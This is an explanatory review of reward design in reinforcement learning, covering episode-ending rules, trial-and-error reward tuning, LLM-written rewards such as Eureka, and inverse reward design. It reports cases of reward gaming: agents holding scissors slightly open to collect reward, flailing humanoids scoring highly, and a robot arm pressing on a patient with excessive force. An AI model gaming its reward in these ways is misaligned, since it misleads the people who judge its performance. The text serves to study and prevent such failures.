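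The researchers realised that the end of an episode could spoil the experiment. They point out that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life by missing it. So they removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, and the agent then experienced dying only as a jump back to the start of the game.

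"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" describes agents trained on curiosity in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with the game scores used only to measure the result. The agents beat random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the network processed the picture, and in some games they scored comparably to agents trained on the score. In a larger training run on Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

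Agents driven by curiosity failed to beat even random play in at least a quarter of the Atari games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, but curiosity did lead to points in most of the others. In Breakout, hitting bricks leaves a more complicated and less predictable pattern, while losing all lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. In Super Mario Bros., most of the new scenery lies further along, so a player has to get past obstacles to see it. Burda and colleagues credit the game designers, who arrange their games so that exploring and making progress mostly coincide.

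In Pong, an observer can easily mistake exploring for playing to win. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, their rallies kept getting longer until the emulator malfunctioned. A player trying to win would try to end each rally, even though long rallies look like excellent play.

### Wrong rewards on recorded data

An agent can also learn the goal from previously collected data. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try out actions of its own. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On Hopper data, the resulting policies often did much better than the recorded behaviour, and sometimes better than policies trained with the true reward. These policies also kept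 the robot upright for longer. The effect appeared with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

Li and colleagues attribute the agent's success with wrong rewards to a combination of two things. Offline algorithms are cautious, assigning low values to actions whose consequences the data do not cover, and the recordings tend to stop early when something goes wrong. In their illustration, an agent has to reach a key on a grid and avoid lava, and the recordings stop at any contact with the lava. A cautious algorithm treats the missing remainder as the worst possible outcome, so it learns to stay on paths that continue. The longest recordings are those that reach the key, and the agent reaches it too, with any of the three wrong rewards.

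In ordinary training, an agent can try things out, so it would learn to end the episode quickly if the negated reward penalized every step. The cautious offline agent learns to keep going even with the negated reward, because the data contain nothing after a fall.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a similar test, with zero or constant rewards, on the same collection of datasets. When the recordings for a task came only from experts, agents trained with these rewards often matched expert performance. Performance fell considerably in Maze2D, where the agent has to travel to randomly placed goals. This fits the explanation, since an agent can't learn which goal to go to by staying close to recorded paths.

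Li and colleagues suggest that anyone who evaluates an offline algorithm should also train it with wrong rewards. If the score hardly changes, the benchmark is a poor test of whether the algorithm uses its reward.

### The Hopper with and without endings

If episode endings convey so much of the goal, algorithms developed with them might fail when they are removed. Voelcker and colleagues tested this on three Hoppers: Gymnasium's, a version of it in which falls don't end the episode, and DeepMind's, which has a different reward and an extra joint. They ran three reward-based algorithms 30 times each. SAC learns directly from the agent's experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment and use it to generate imagined experience to train on. The original papers for all three algorithms reported results on the Gymnasium-style Hopper.

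| Algorithm | Gymnasium | Gymnasium without endings | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | About the same | Learns, but struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | About the same | No reward |

A researcher who tested only on Gymnasium's Hopper would have concluded that a learned model helps or at least does no harm, but one who tested only on DeepMind's Hopper would have rejected learned models. Some tuning of MBPO and ALM did not improve their results on DeepMind's version enough to change that conclusion.

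Removing the endings hurt only MBPO (middle column), so the lack of endings alone can't explain why ALM also failed on DeepMind's Hopper. Algorithms with learned models also don't always fail without endings. Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, which uses a learned model, performs strongly on DeepMind's version, though they take this from its developers' results and did not run it themselves.

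The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, uses no reward. It tries to learn a set of "skills" that a discriminator can tell apart. In the original results, on a Hopper whose episodes end when it falls, the skills were various kinds of movement. On DeepMind's Hopper, whose episodes continue after a fall, Voelcker and colleagues got static poses. The robot took up a position within the first 50 to 100 steps and then mostly stayed in it. Poses are easy to tell apart, and the robot can hold one while lying on the ground if falling doesn't end the episode. This is good reason to suspect that the rule about falling was partly responsible for results credited to the algorithm. However, the evidence is weaker than for the other three algorithms, because it consists of pictures of 8 of the 20 skills from a single run, on a robot whose body also differs from the original Hopper's.

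In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) extended the comparison to six tasks from Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, and 15 from DeepMind's suite. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks, but it never outperformed a random policy on six of the DeepMind tasks. They doubt that episode endings fully explain the difference, because MBPO did fairly well on a two-legged walker in both collections, although only Gym ends the episode after a fall.

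In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), the same two researchers traced much of the failure to the way MBPO's model learns. One network predicts both the robot's next state and the reward. In DeepMind's suite the reward is never more than 1, so errors in predicting it counted too little compared with errors in predicting the state. On a task where a humanoid has to stand, the predicted rewards stayed close to 0. Since 95 per cent of the training data came from the model, the agent learned mostly from steps that appeared to earn almost no reward.

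After Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the predictions and changed how the model predicts the next state, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. On the other two, the Hopper tasks "stand" and "hop", removing a contact sensor from the robot's observations brought MBPO up to SAC's level on "stand" but not on "hop". So the range of the reward explains more of the general gap than episode endings do, and the failure on the original Hopper task is still not fully explained.

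### Whether endings are part of the task

A defender of benchmarks could object that there is no leak here, because the rule that ends an episode is a legitimate part of the task. Anderson defined pole balancing by the failures to avoid, and a real robot that falls may break, which would end the episode anyway. Ending an episode is also mathematically the same as giving a reward of 0 at every later step, so the rule is as much a part of the specification as the reward formula.

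Relying on an environment's rules to fill gaps in the reward seems reasonable when the question is how well an algorithm optimises a known goal. The designers are supposed to give the agent that goal, and it hardly matters which part of the code contains it. Li and colleagues see an opportunity in robotics and medicine, where people often intervene before a disaster. Recordings from these fields therefore tend to contain mostly acceptable behaviour, and careful selection of the data might make up for a poor reward.

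The objection is much weaker when researchers are testing whether an algorithm can learn a goal from people, because the end of an episode then reveals part of that goal. The documentation for the imitation library allows some exceptions. If a robot hand has to solve a Rubik's cube, ending the episode when the robot falls reveals very little of the solution, and researchers can use this rule as long as they disclose it.

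An environment's rules can't make up for gaps in the reward if someone copies the reward formula without them. How much is lost depends on the task. Cart Pole's formula would be worthless without the rule that ends the episode when the pole tips too far, because it gives the same reward at every step. But SAC and ALM did about as well on Gymnasium's Hopper when episodes didn't end early, presumably because Hopper's formula includes a bonus for being upright.

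Newer environments still end episodes in ways that give information about the goal. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) describes software for training simulated animals, including a rat and a fruit fly, to reproduce recorded movements. An episode ends when the body's position, orientation or joint angles stray too far from the recording. The stated purpose is to avoid spending training time on states from which the animal can't recover. But with this rule, even a constant reward of +1 per step would favour staying within those limits of the recording. That does no harm when the aim is to copy the recording, though it would make the environment a poor test of whether an algorithm can work out the aim for itself.

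There seem to be no direct tests from 2025 or 2026 of how much of the goal current benchmarks reveal through their rules. A simple test would be to replace the reward with +1 at every step, then with −1, and publish both scores next to the usual one.

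## How rewards are tuned by trial and error, by people and by language models

Someone who trains agents on published benchmarks may never have to write a reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most research reports results on established benchmarks with predefined rewards. People who do write a reward seldom get it right at the first attempt. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, describes what they usually do next:

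1. Design a candidate problem, including its reward function.
2. Pick a learning algorithm to test it with.
3. Train a policy.
4. If the policy isn't right, change the problem, especially the reward, and repeat.

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of these, 22 had used trial and error on their most recent reward, and 15 had started from a reward that somebody else had written. Thirteen had changed the reward because their agent had stopped improving, and seven had closed a loophole after seeing their agent exploit it. All eight teams of driving researchers who described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had also used trial and error.

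The fourth step relies on someone who can tell by looking whether the policy is right. When that person notices a fault, they add a term or change a weight and train again. They can only correct faults that show up, which depends on the learner and the environment. Suppose a reward function for the Hopper gives a higher score for sliding on its side than for hopping. If the algorithm in step 2 never discovers sliding, the designer sees a robot that hops and publishes the reward function. Someone with a better algorithm may then get a robot that slides.

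### Reward and fitness

Changing a reward to get one algorithm past a plateau is legitimate if the reward is only a means of training. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the *reward*, which the agent learns to maximise, from the *fitness*, by which its designer judges the result. They took the word "fitness" from evolution. Animals evolved to reproduce, but hunger, thirst and curiosity drive their behaviour from hour to hour.

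Let $h$ be the complete history of an agent $A$ that learns in an environment $E$ with the reward function $r$, and let $F(h)$ be its fitness. The optimal reward function is then

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,[F(h)]$$

where the average runs over the environments that the designer cares about. The history includes the time the agent spends learning, so a reward that teaches quickly has an advantage over one that teaches the same thing slowly.

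Their main example, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a six-by-six grid with some walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating removes its hunger for one step, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking doesn't add to it directly.

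Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers:

| State | Best reward found |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

The best reward makes a hungry agent slightly better off when it isn't thirsty, although fitness does not depend on thirst. Over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, it produced more fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. A difference of 0.04 between the first two rows worked best. Some rewards made water so attractive that agents were thirsty far less often but ate too little.

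If learning were perfect, rewarding fitness directly would be enough. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward helps because real agents have limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. The bird has to plan eight steps ahead to find its way to every worm. An additional reward for actions it hadn't tried recently made no difference to birds that could plan that far, but it helped birds with a shorter horizon a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward.

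Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, whereas benchmark users keep the reward and change the learner. A term that compensated for a weakness in an algorithm from ten years ago therefore stays in the formula, where it may do nothing for a newer algorithm or may hinder it.

### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that has learned the quirks of its training data. They define a *learning context* as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let $M$ be the true measure of performance, $D_1$ the contexts in which the designer tested the reward, and $D$ the wider range of contexts in which people might use it. A reward function $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ exists such that

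$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_1] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_2]$$

In other words, $r_1$ trains better agents in the designer's own tests and worse ones elsewhere.

To see how common this could be, they went back to Hungry Thirsty, with episodes of 200 steps. They gave each of the four states one of nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded rewards that plainly favoured sitting at the water, leaving 5,196 reward functions. With each, they trained ten agents by Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. They did this with three discount factors and two learning rates, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed over all of training.

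They also compared four algorithms: Q-learning and the neural-network methods PPO, A2C and DDQN. Because these take longer to train, they used only 107 rewards, all written by people in the study described below. The table shows how well the rankings in each pair of contexts agree, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Contexts compared | Reward functions | τ |
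|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it also beats it at 0.8 about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

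The researchers repeated the most extreme cases and found the same pattern. One reward gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 new runs, agents trained with it were not hungry for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99. One plausible reason is that an endless series of −1s adds up to −5 at 0.8 but to −100 at 0.99, so a learner whose estimates start near zero has to adjust them much more at 0.99.

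These numbers probably overstate the problem a little. With only ten runs per reward, the rankings are noisy, and noise pulls τ towards 0. In the first comparison of DDQN and A2C, for example, one reward gave a total of 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is a smaller gap but still a large one. Changing the discount factor also arguably changes the task, not just the learner. Finally, nobody would have written most of the 5,196 rewards on purpose.

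Some of the winners were also simple. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for being fed, regardless of thirst. This is the true measure, scaled and shifted, and a shift can't change the ranking of policies when all episodes have the same length. The same reward did at least as well as the winners for discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 in those settings, but clearly worse than the winner for the higher learning rate in that setting. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true measure. So a reward close to the goal seems to transfer better between settings than one full of hints, provided that the learner can learn from it.

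Overfitting matters for benchmarks because researchers often test part of an algorithm by removing it and checking whether performance falls. If somebody tuned the reward with that part in place, performance may fall just because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. The change in ranking between Meta-World's two sets of rewards shows that the problem also occurs beyond small grids.

### Thirty people design a reward

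Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people from four American universities design reward functions. All had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had about an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and could train as many agents as time allowed. The designers of the ten best agents won a bonus of ten dollars. The first 12 participants struggled, so the researchers reduced the grid to four by four for the other 18.

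All but one of the participants added hints of their own, although any of the available algorithms could learn from the true measure alone. They tried about four different rewards on average.

To check the final rewards, the researchers calculated the best policy under each one, using the participant's discount factor, and compared it with the best policy under the true measure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants, or 53 per cent, had written rewards that would have led even an agent that learned perfectly to do the wrong thing.

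The trial-and-error loop partly explains this. The program chose new corners for the food and water each time a participant trained an agent, and 4 of the 12 possible layouts were the hard case, with food and water in opposite corners. A participant who tested a reward only once therefore had a two-in-three chance of not testing it on the hard case.

The second headline result is that 68 per cent of participants overfit their rewards. That figure covers only the 22 people who tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. The researchers trained agents again on all of these people's rewards, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm.

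One participant tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], listed in the order of the table of states above, and later settled on [−5, 15, 5, 100]. An agent trained with DDQN stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode under the first reward and 0.2 under the second. Multiplying the first reward by 100 gives [−10, 10, −10, 100], which is close to the second, so the goal had hardly changed. The larger numbers presumably made DDQN learn poorly.

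The 68 per cent figure is less reliable than the 53 per cent one. "Much better" meant a difference of at least four fed steps per episode. With four rewards and three algorithms, an average participant had about nine chances to be counted as overfitting. The test also ignored the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. It therefore shows that people often discarded a reward that would have worked better in someone else's setup, but not that their final reward was the better one in their own, as the formal definition requires.

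### Rating moments instead of adding up

Booth and colleagues analysed what the participants said aloud as they worked. Twenty-five of the 30 chose the four numbers by judging how good each state was. One explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got 1, and that being both was worst, so it got −1. This participant submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], under which the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode.

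Such numbers make sense as ratings of single moments. But the learner adds them up, so the time the agent spends in each state matters as much as how good the state is. Only about 30 per cent of participants mentioned this.

The reward [−1, 0.5, 1, 1] shows how adding up rewards goes wrong. It looks reasonable because being fed scores highest, being hungry and thirsty scores lowest, and being hungry but not thirsty falls in between. Suppose the food is six steps from the water.

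An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. An agent that travels back and forth becomes thirsty again about ten steps after each drink. A typical round trip looks like this:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 4 | 1 | 4 |
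| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole trip | 17 | 0.09 | 1.5 |

An agent receives more than five times as much reward per step for staying at the water as for travelling, so the better it learns, the more likely it is to never eat.

This estimate ignores discounting and the first few steps of an episode, and it replaces the random return of thirst with its average. Thirst sometimes returns on the way to the food, so the agent has to turn back, and sometimes holds off through a long meal. Averaging over all these cases gives the traveller about 0.18 per step instead of 0.09. The estimate also assumes that constant drinking prevents thirst completely. If the agent at the water were thirsty one step in ten, it would earn about 0.35 per step, still well above the traveller's 0.18.

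Compared with a step at the water, a step of eating gains 0.5 and a thirsty step loses 1.5. The agent would therefore need 18 steps of eating to make up for a thirsty walk home of six steps. Even if it started at the food with its thirst quenched, it could expect only about ten steps of eating.

Under the true measure, [0, 0, 1, 1], staying at the water earns nothing, so any meal makes leaving worthwhile. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found also avoids the trap. It reduces a small penalty when the agent is not thirsty, but an agent that stays at the water still loses 0.01 per step.

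The same arithmetic explains why some rewards passed in one layout and failed in another. One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], under which a thirsty step earns only 0.55 less than a step spent at the water. On the four-by-four grid, neighbouring corners can be as little as three steps apart, and four steps of eating make up for the walk back. Opposite corners can be nine steps apart, so the agent would need about ten steps of eating to make up for the return, and it might get thirsty before it arrives. The participant evidently fell into this trap despite remarking during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

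These results come from one small task. Everyone could see what the agent was supposed to do, and the true measure fit in one line of code. Most participants were students working under time pressure. Professionals with more time would probably make fewer mistakes on this task, but their own work usually requires assigning values to more than four states.

### Separating the goal from the hints

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the problem and one that anybody may change as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox similarly advises designers to first write a reward that measures outcomes and add a separate shaping reward only if the agent needs one. The two rewards can then have different discount factors, and plotting both returns during training helps with debugging.

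This would make comparisons between algorithms fairer, because each algorithm could have its own hints while the measure stayed the same. It is less clear whether it would prevent bad rewards. Participants in the study already had both plots, one of the number of fed steps per episode and one of the return under their own reward, but more than half still submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. The advice also assumes that someone can write down the true measure, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge is often hard.

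Another remedy is to change the environment so that the designer does not keep testing the reward in the same few situations. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program proposes new environments that are likely to expose faults in the current reward, and the designer then revises it. Fourteen robotics experts tried this on simplified driving tasks, over four rounds of revision. There was no true reward to compare theirs with, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. This method addresses the weakness of trial and error more directly, because it searches for difficult environments instead of waiting for them to turn up, but it can still only reveal faults that the designer recognises.

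Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a more radical response, called inverse reward design. It assumes that the reward will be wrong somewhere, so the agent treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Language models take over the loop

Researchers have long tried to automate the search for rewards. Singh and colleagues tried every reward on their list, and others soon used evolutionary algorithms. Eureka, published in 2023, uses a language model. The model takes a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains one policy with each of them and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. It then gives the model data on how the value of each term in that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

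Many variants followed. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and crosses them, RF-Agent organises them in a search tree, and R* recombines their parts. To save training time, CARD first checks whether a new reward ranks recorded successes above recorded failures. RDA asks a model that can interpret images to judge how well the agent did from frames of its behaviour.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares these six methods on 21 tasks, with the same language model writing all the rewards. "Iterative reward design" is the paper's name for the loop. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, while CARD trained only four. REvolve performed best overall, and most of the differences among the others were too small to be sure of. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as giving the model tips on reward engineering or showing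 it the environment's source code, and only four clearly helped.

On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, Eureka did about equally well whether it tried 16 rewards at once or revised a single reward 16 times, but revision helped on three of the harder tasks, such as inserting a peg.

Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's reference reward. The study measured this with a distance that ignores shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, the language model's first drafts were already about 0.2 to 0.3 away from the reference reward, although the model never saw it. By the fifth round, the rewards were if anything slightly further away.

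One explanation is that the model fills in what the description leaves out, as a human reader would, using general knowledge of what people mean by opening a drawer. Another is that it memorized the benchmark's public code, and the paper acknowledges that some information may have leaked this way. The distance also covers only situations that a competent policy gets into, so two rewards that agree in those situations can still disagree about an agent that does something bizarre.

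Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R* need a score to rank the reward functions that a language model drafts. On three of the four benchmarks, that score was the return under the reference reward, although the model didn't see the reference reward itself. The selection therefore didn't account for anything the designers of the reference reward had left out.

### What people saw in the videos

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of agents trained by these methods, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated most of the clips on five-point scales for how fully the agent completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation is 1 if the researchers and the benchmark rank the clips in the same order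 and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gymnasium's robots | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

On Meta-World, people and benchmark mostly agreed. They disagreed on the last two, but in opposite directions.

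In Assistax, a simulated robot arm looks after a patient, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch. People rated the agents more highly than the benchmark did, because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose. It was difficult to see in the video whether the tool was touching the right spot, or how hard. One policy that scored well on the reference reward for scratching at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they evidently weren't enough to prevent this. The same policy scored badly on a second Assistax reward, which is meant to represent the patient's preferences.

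In HumanoidBench, a simulated human-shaped robot has to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies scored above 75 per cent on the reference reward, but their robots flailed their way forward, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

A strange gait could come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. To check, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these received about as much reward as the flailing robots. So the reward function does give high scores to such behaviour. This doesn't prove that rocking scores higher than a proper walk would, but a benchmark that counts any score above some threshold as success doesn't distinguish between them.

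The study had only two raters, both co-authors, so it supports some conclusions much better than others. A handful of clips is enough to show that a robot can score highly without walking, and anyone can check this by watching them. The evidence about the scratching robot is also strong, because its force was measured rather than judged by the raters. The evidence is weaker on how often high scores hide bad behaviour. The interval for Assistax runs from no agreement to strong agreement. The interval for HumanoidBench is based on two tasks, and nearly all the naturalness ratings there were the lowest possible.

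The two raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), though these figures come from only 17 and 24 clips that both had rated. They were sure of almost all their naturalness ratings for the humanoid, but of only about half for the arm in Assistax. This makes sense, since most people know what walking looks like, but few have a settled idea of how a robot should scratch an arm. Naturalness would therefore be easiest to add to the reward where unnatural movement is already obvious.

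A model that judges videos could in principle replace the human raters, as it does in RDA, but it is limited by the same camera angles. In this study, the judging model was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On high-scoring ones, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets its least accurate feedback when its policies are nearly good enough.

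### Counting the rewards that agents gamed

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward functions that Eureka and a later method, URDP, generated for 20 tasks in which two simulated hands handle objects.

| Outcome of training | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, but the agent fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Almost no reward and no success | 21.2% | 12.6% |

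In one of the gamed cases, the agent was supposed to open a pair of scissors. The language model had included a reward term for the scissors being open, so the agent held them slightly open and collected the reward at every step without finishing the task. This is much the same mistake as rewarding a hungry agent for not being thirsty. In both cases, the rewarded state is a sign of progress toward the goal, but the agent can keep collecting the reward by staying in that state.

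These percentages cover all the rewards that the methods generated, and Eureka discards most of its candidates. A gamed reward gets a low task score, so the selection step should usually remove it. The percentages therefore measure how often the language model writes a bad reward, not how often the final reward is bad.

Yang and colleagues want to avoid trial and error on each new task. They trained 4,200 policies on 14 of the tasks with varying reward weights, and used the results to estimate which quantities contribute to success. A language model then wrote rewards for the six remaining tasks using only those quantities. The resulting policies succeeded 85 per cent of the time on average, without any rounds of revision. When the language model had to guess the causal relationships from the task description instead, the average fell to 9 per cent. In this setting at least, knowing what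 words like "lift" and "open" mean was not enough to reliably identify which terms belong in a reward.

The method does the trial and error earlier, so several tasks can share the work. It still judges success by the score that comes with each task. If that score doesn't measure force, a policy that wrenches the scissors apart counts as a success, and a reward that encourages wrenching will not appear among the 10.4 per cent.

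## Why a reward that works in one environment fails in another

A designer who tunes a reward until the agent behaves well knows that the reward works in the training environments. But many other reward functions would have led to the same best behaviour there, and they may assign different rewards in situations that never arose in training. A new environment can include those situations, and the agent's good behaviour in training doesn't show which reward function is right for them.

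### Lava on the map

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid to reach a target. The designer's training maps contain only path and grass. Each path cell earns −1 and each grass cell −3, because the designer wants the robot to hurry and keep off the grass. The program also has a reward value for lava, which is still 0 because the designer never thought about lava.

On a new map, the robot can reach the target over six path cells or two lava cells. The path earns −6 and the lava 0, so the robot crosses the lava. Because all other ground has a negative reward, a reward of 0 makes lava the best ground on the map, even though 0 may look neutral.

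More training would not have exposed the mistake. If lava's true value is $w$, the return of a route is

$$G = -n_{\text{path}} - 3\,n_{\text{grass}} + w\,n_{\text{lava}}$$

where each $n$ is the number of cells of that kind on the route. On the training maps $n_{\text{lava}}$ is always 0, so $w$ drops out. Values of 0, −1 and −100 give every possible route the same return, and even a perfect learning algorithm with unlimited test runs would show no difference between them. On the new map the lava route is worth $2w$, so the robot should take the path if $w$ is below −3.

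A milder version of the problem occurs with terrain the designer did consider. Suppose a training map offers a choice between four path cells and two grass cells. The robot takes the path whenever each grass cell is worth less than −2, so values of −3 and −50 lead to the same route. If a new map has a detour of ten path cells around two grass cells, a robot trained with −3 walks across the grass and one trained with −50 goes around. A courier would probably want the robot that crosses the grass, and a gardener would probably want the one that goes around it.

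### How much behaviour reveals about a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate harmless ambiguity about the reward from harmful ambiguity. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in their units and zero point, so they lead to the same behaviour in every environment where the agent can't end an episode early. The ambiguity is harmful when two rewards both explain the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

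Amin and Singh show that watching the agent in more environments can remove the harmful kind of ambiguity about its reward. A few well-chosen environments are enough if the experimenter can freely choose how actions move the agent between states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar result for several experts who share a reward but act in different environments, while one expert in one environment is not enough. In the example, one training map with a choice between path and lava would have revealed the problem, but the designer would have had to think of lava to include it.

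A reward can also fail after a change less conspicuous than the addition of lava. Suppose each step forward on a windy bridge is equally likely to land a robot on the left or the right side. One reward function gives 2 for landing on the left and 0 for the right, and another gives the reverse. Both average 1 per step, so they lead to the same best behaviour. If the wind changes and the robot always lands on the left, the first gives 2 per step and the second gives 0.

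Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. If an action has different consequences in the training environment and the new one, then for any average value we choose, some reward gives the action that value in the new environment and still fits the best behaviour in training as well as the true reward does. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads. It applies to data such as expert demonstrations, whereas people who compared a step to the left with a step to the right could tell the two bridge rewards apart.

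*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a reward learned from behaviour remains reliable if only the agent's starting position changes, but may not if the discount factor or the effects of actions change. These worst-case results show that a bad reward can fit the training behaviour, not that a designer is likely to write one.

### Inverse reward design

If the designer's reward is unreliable outside the training maps, the agent could take that into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out how, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In this literature, the reward the designer writes is called the *proxy*, and the reward that would express the intended objective is called the *true reward*.

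Let $\tilde w$ be the values in the proxy, $w^*$ the true values, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. An agent that optimises the proxy in $\tilde M$ crosses a certain average number of cells of each kind, which $\tilde\phi$ lists. The first step is the likelihood, the probability that the designer would write this proxy if the true values were $w^*$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)$$

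The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces. $\beta$ measures the designer's reliability. When $\beta$ is 0, the designer writes rewards at random, and when it is high, the designer almost always writes one of the best rewards.

The second step uses Bayes' rule to get the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\; P(w^*)$$

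$P(w^*)$ is the candidate's probability before anyone sees the proxy. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums the exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without this sum, a candidate that gives a high return to everything would look likely whichever proxy the designer wrote.

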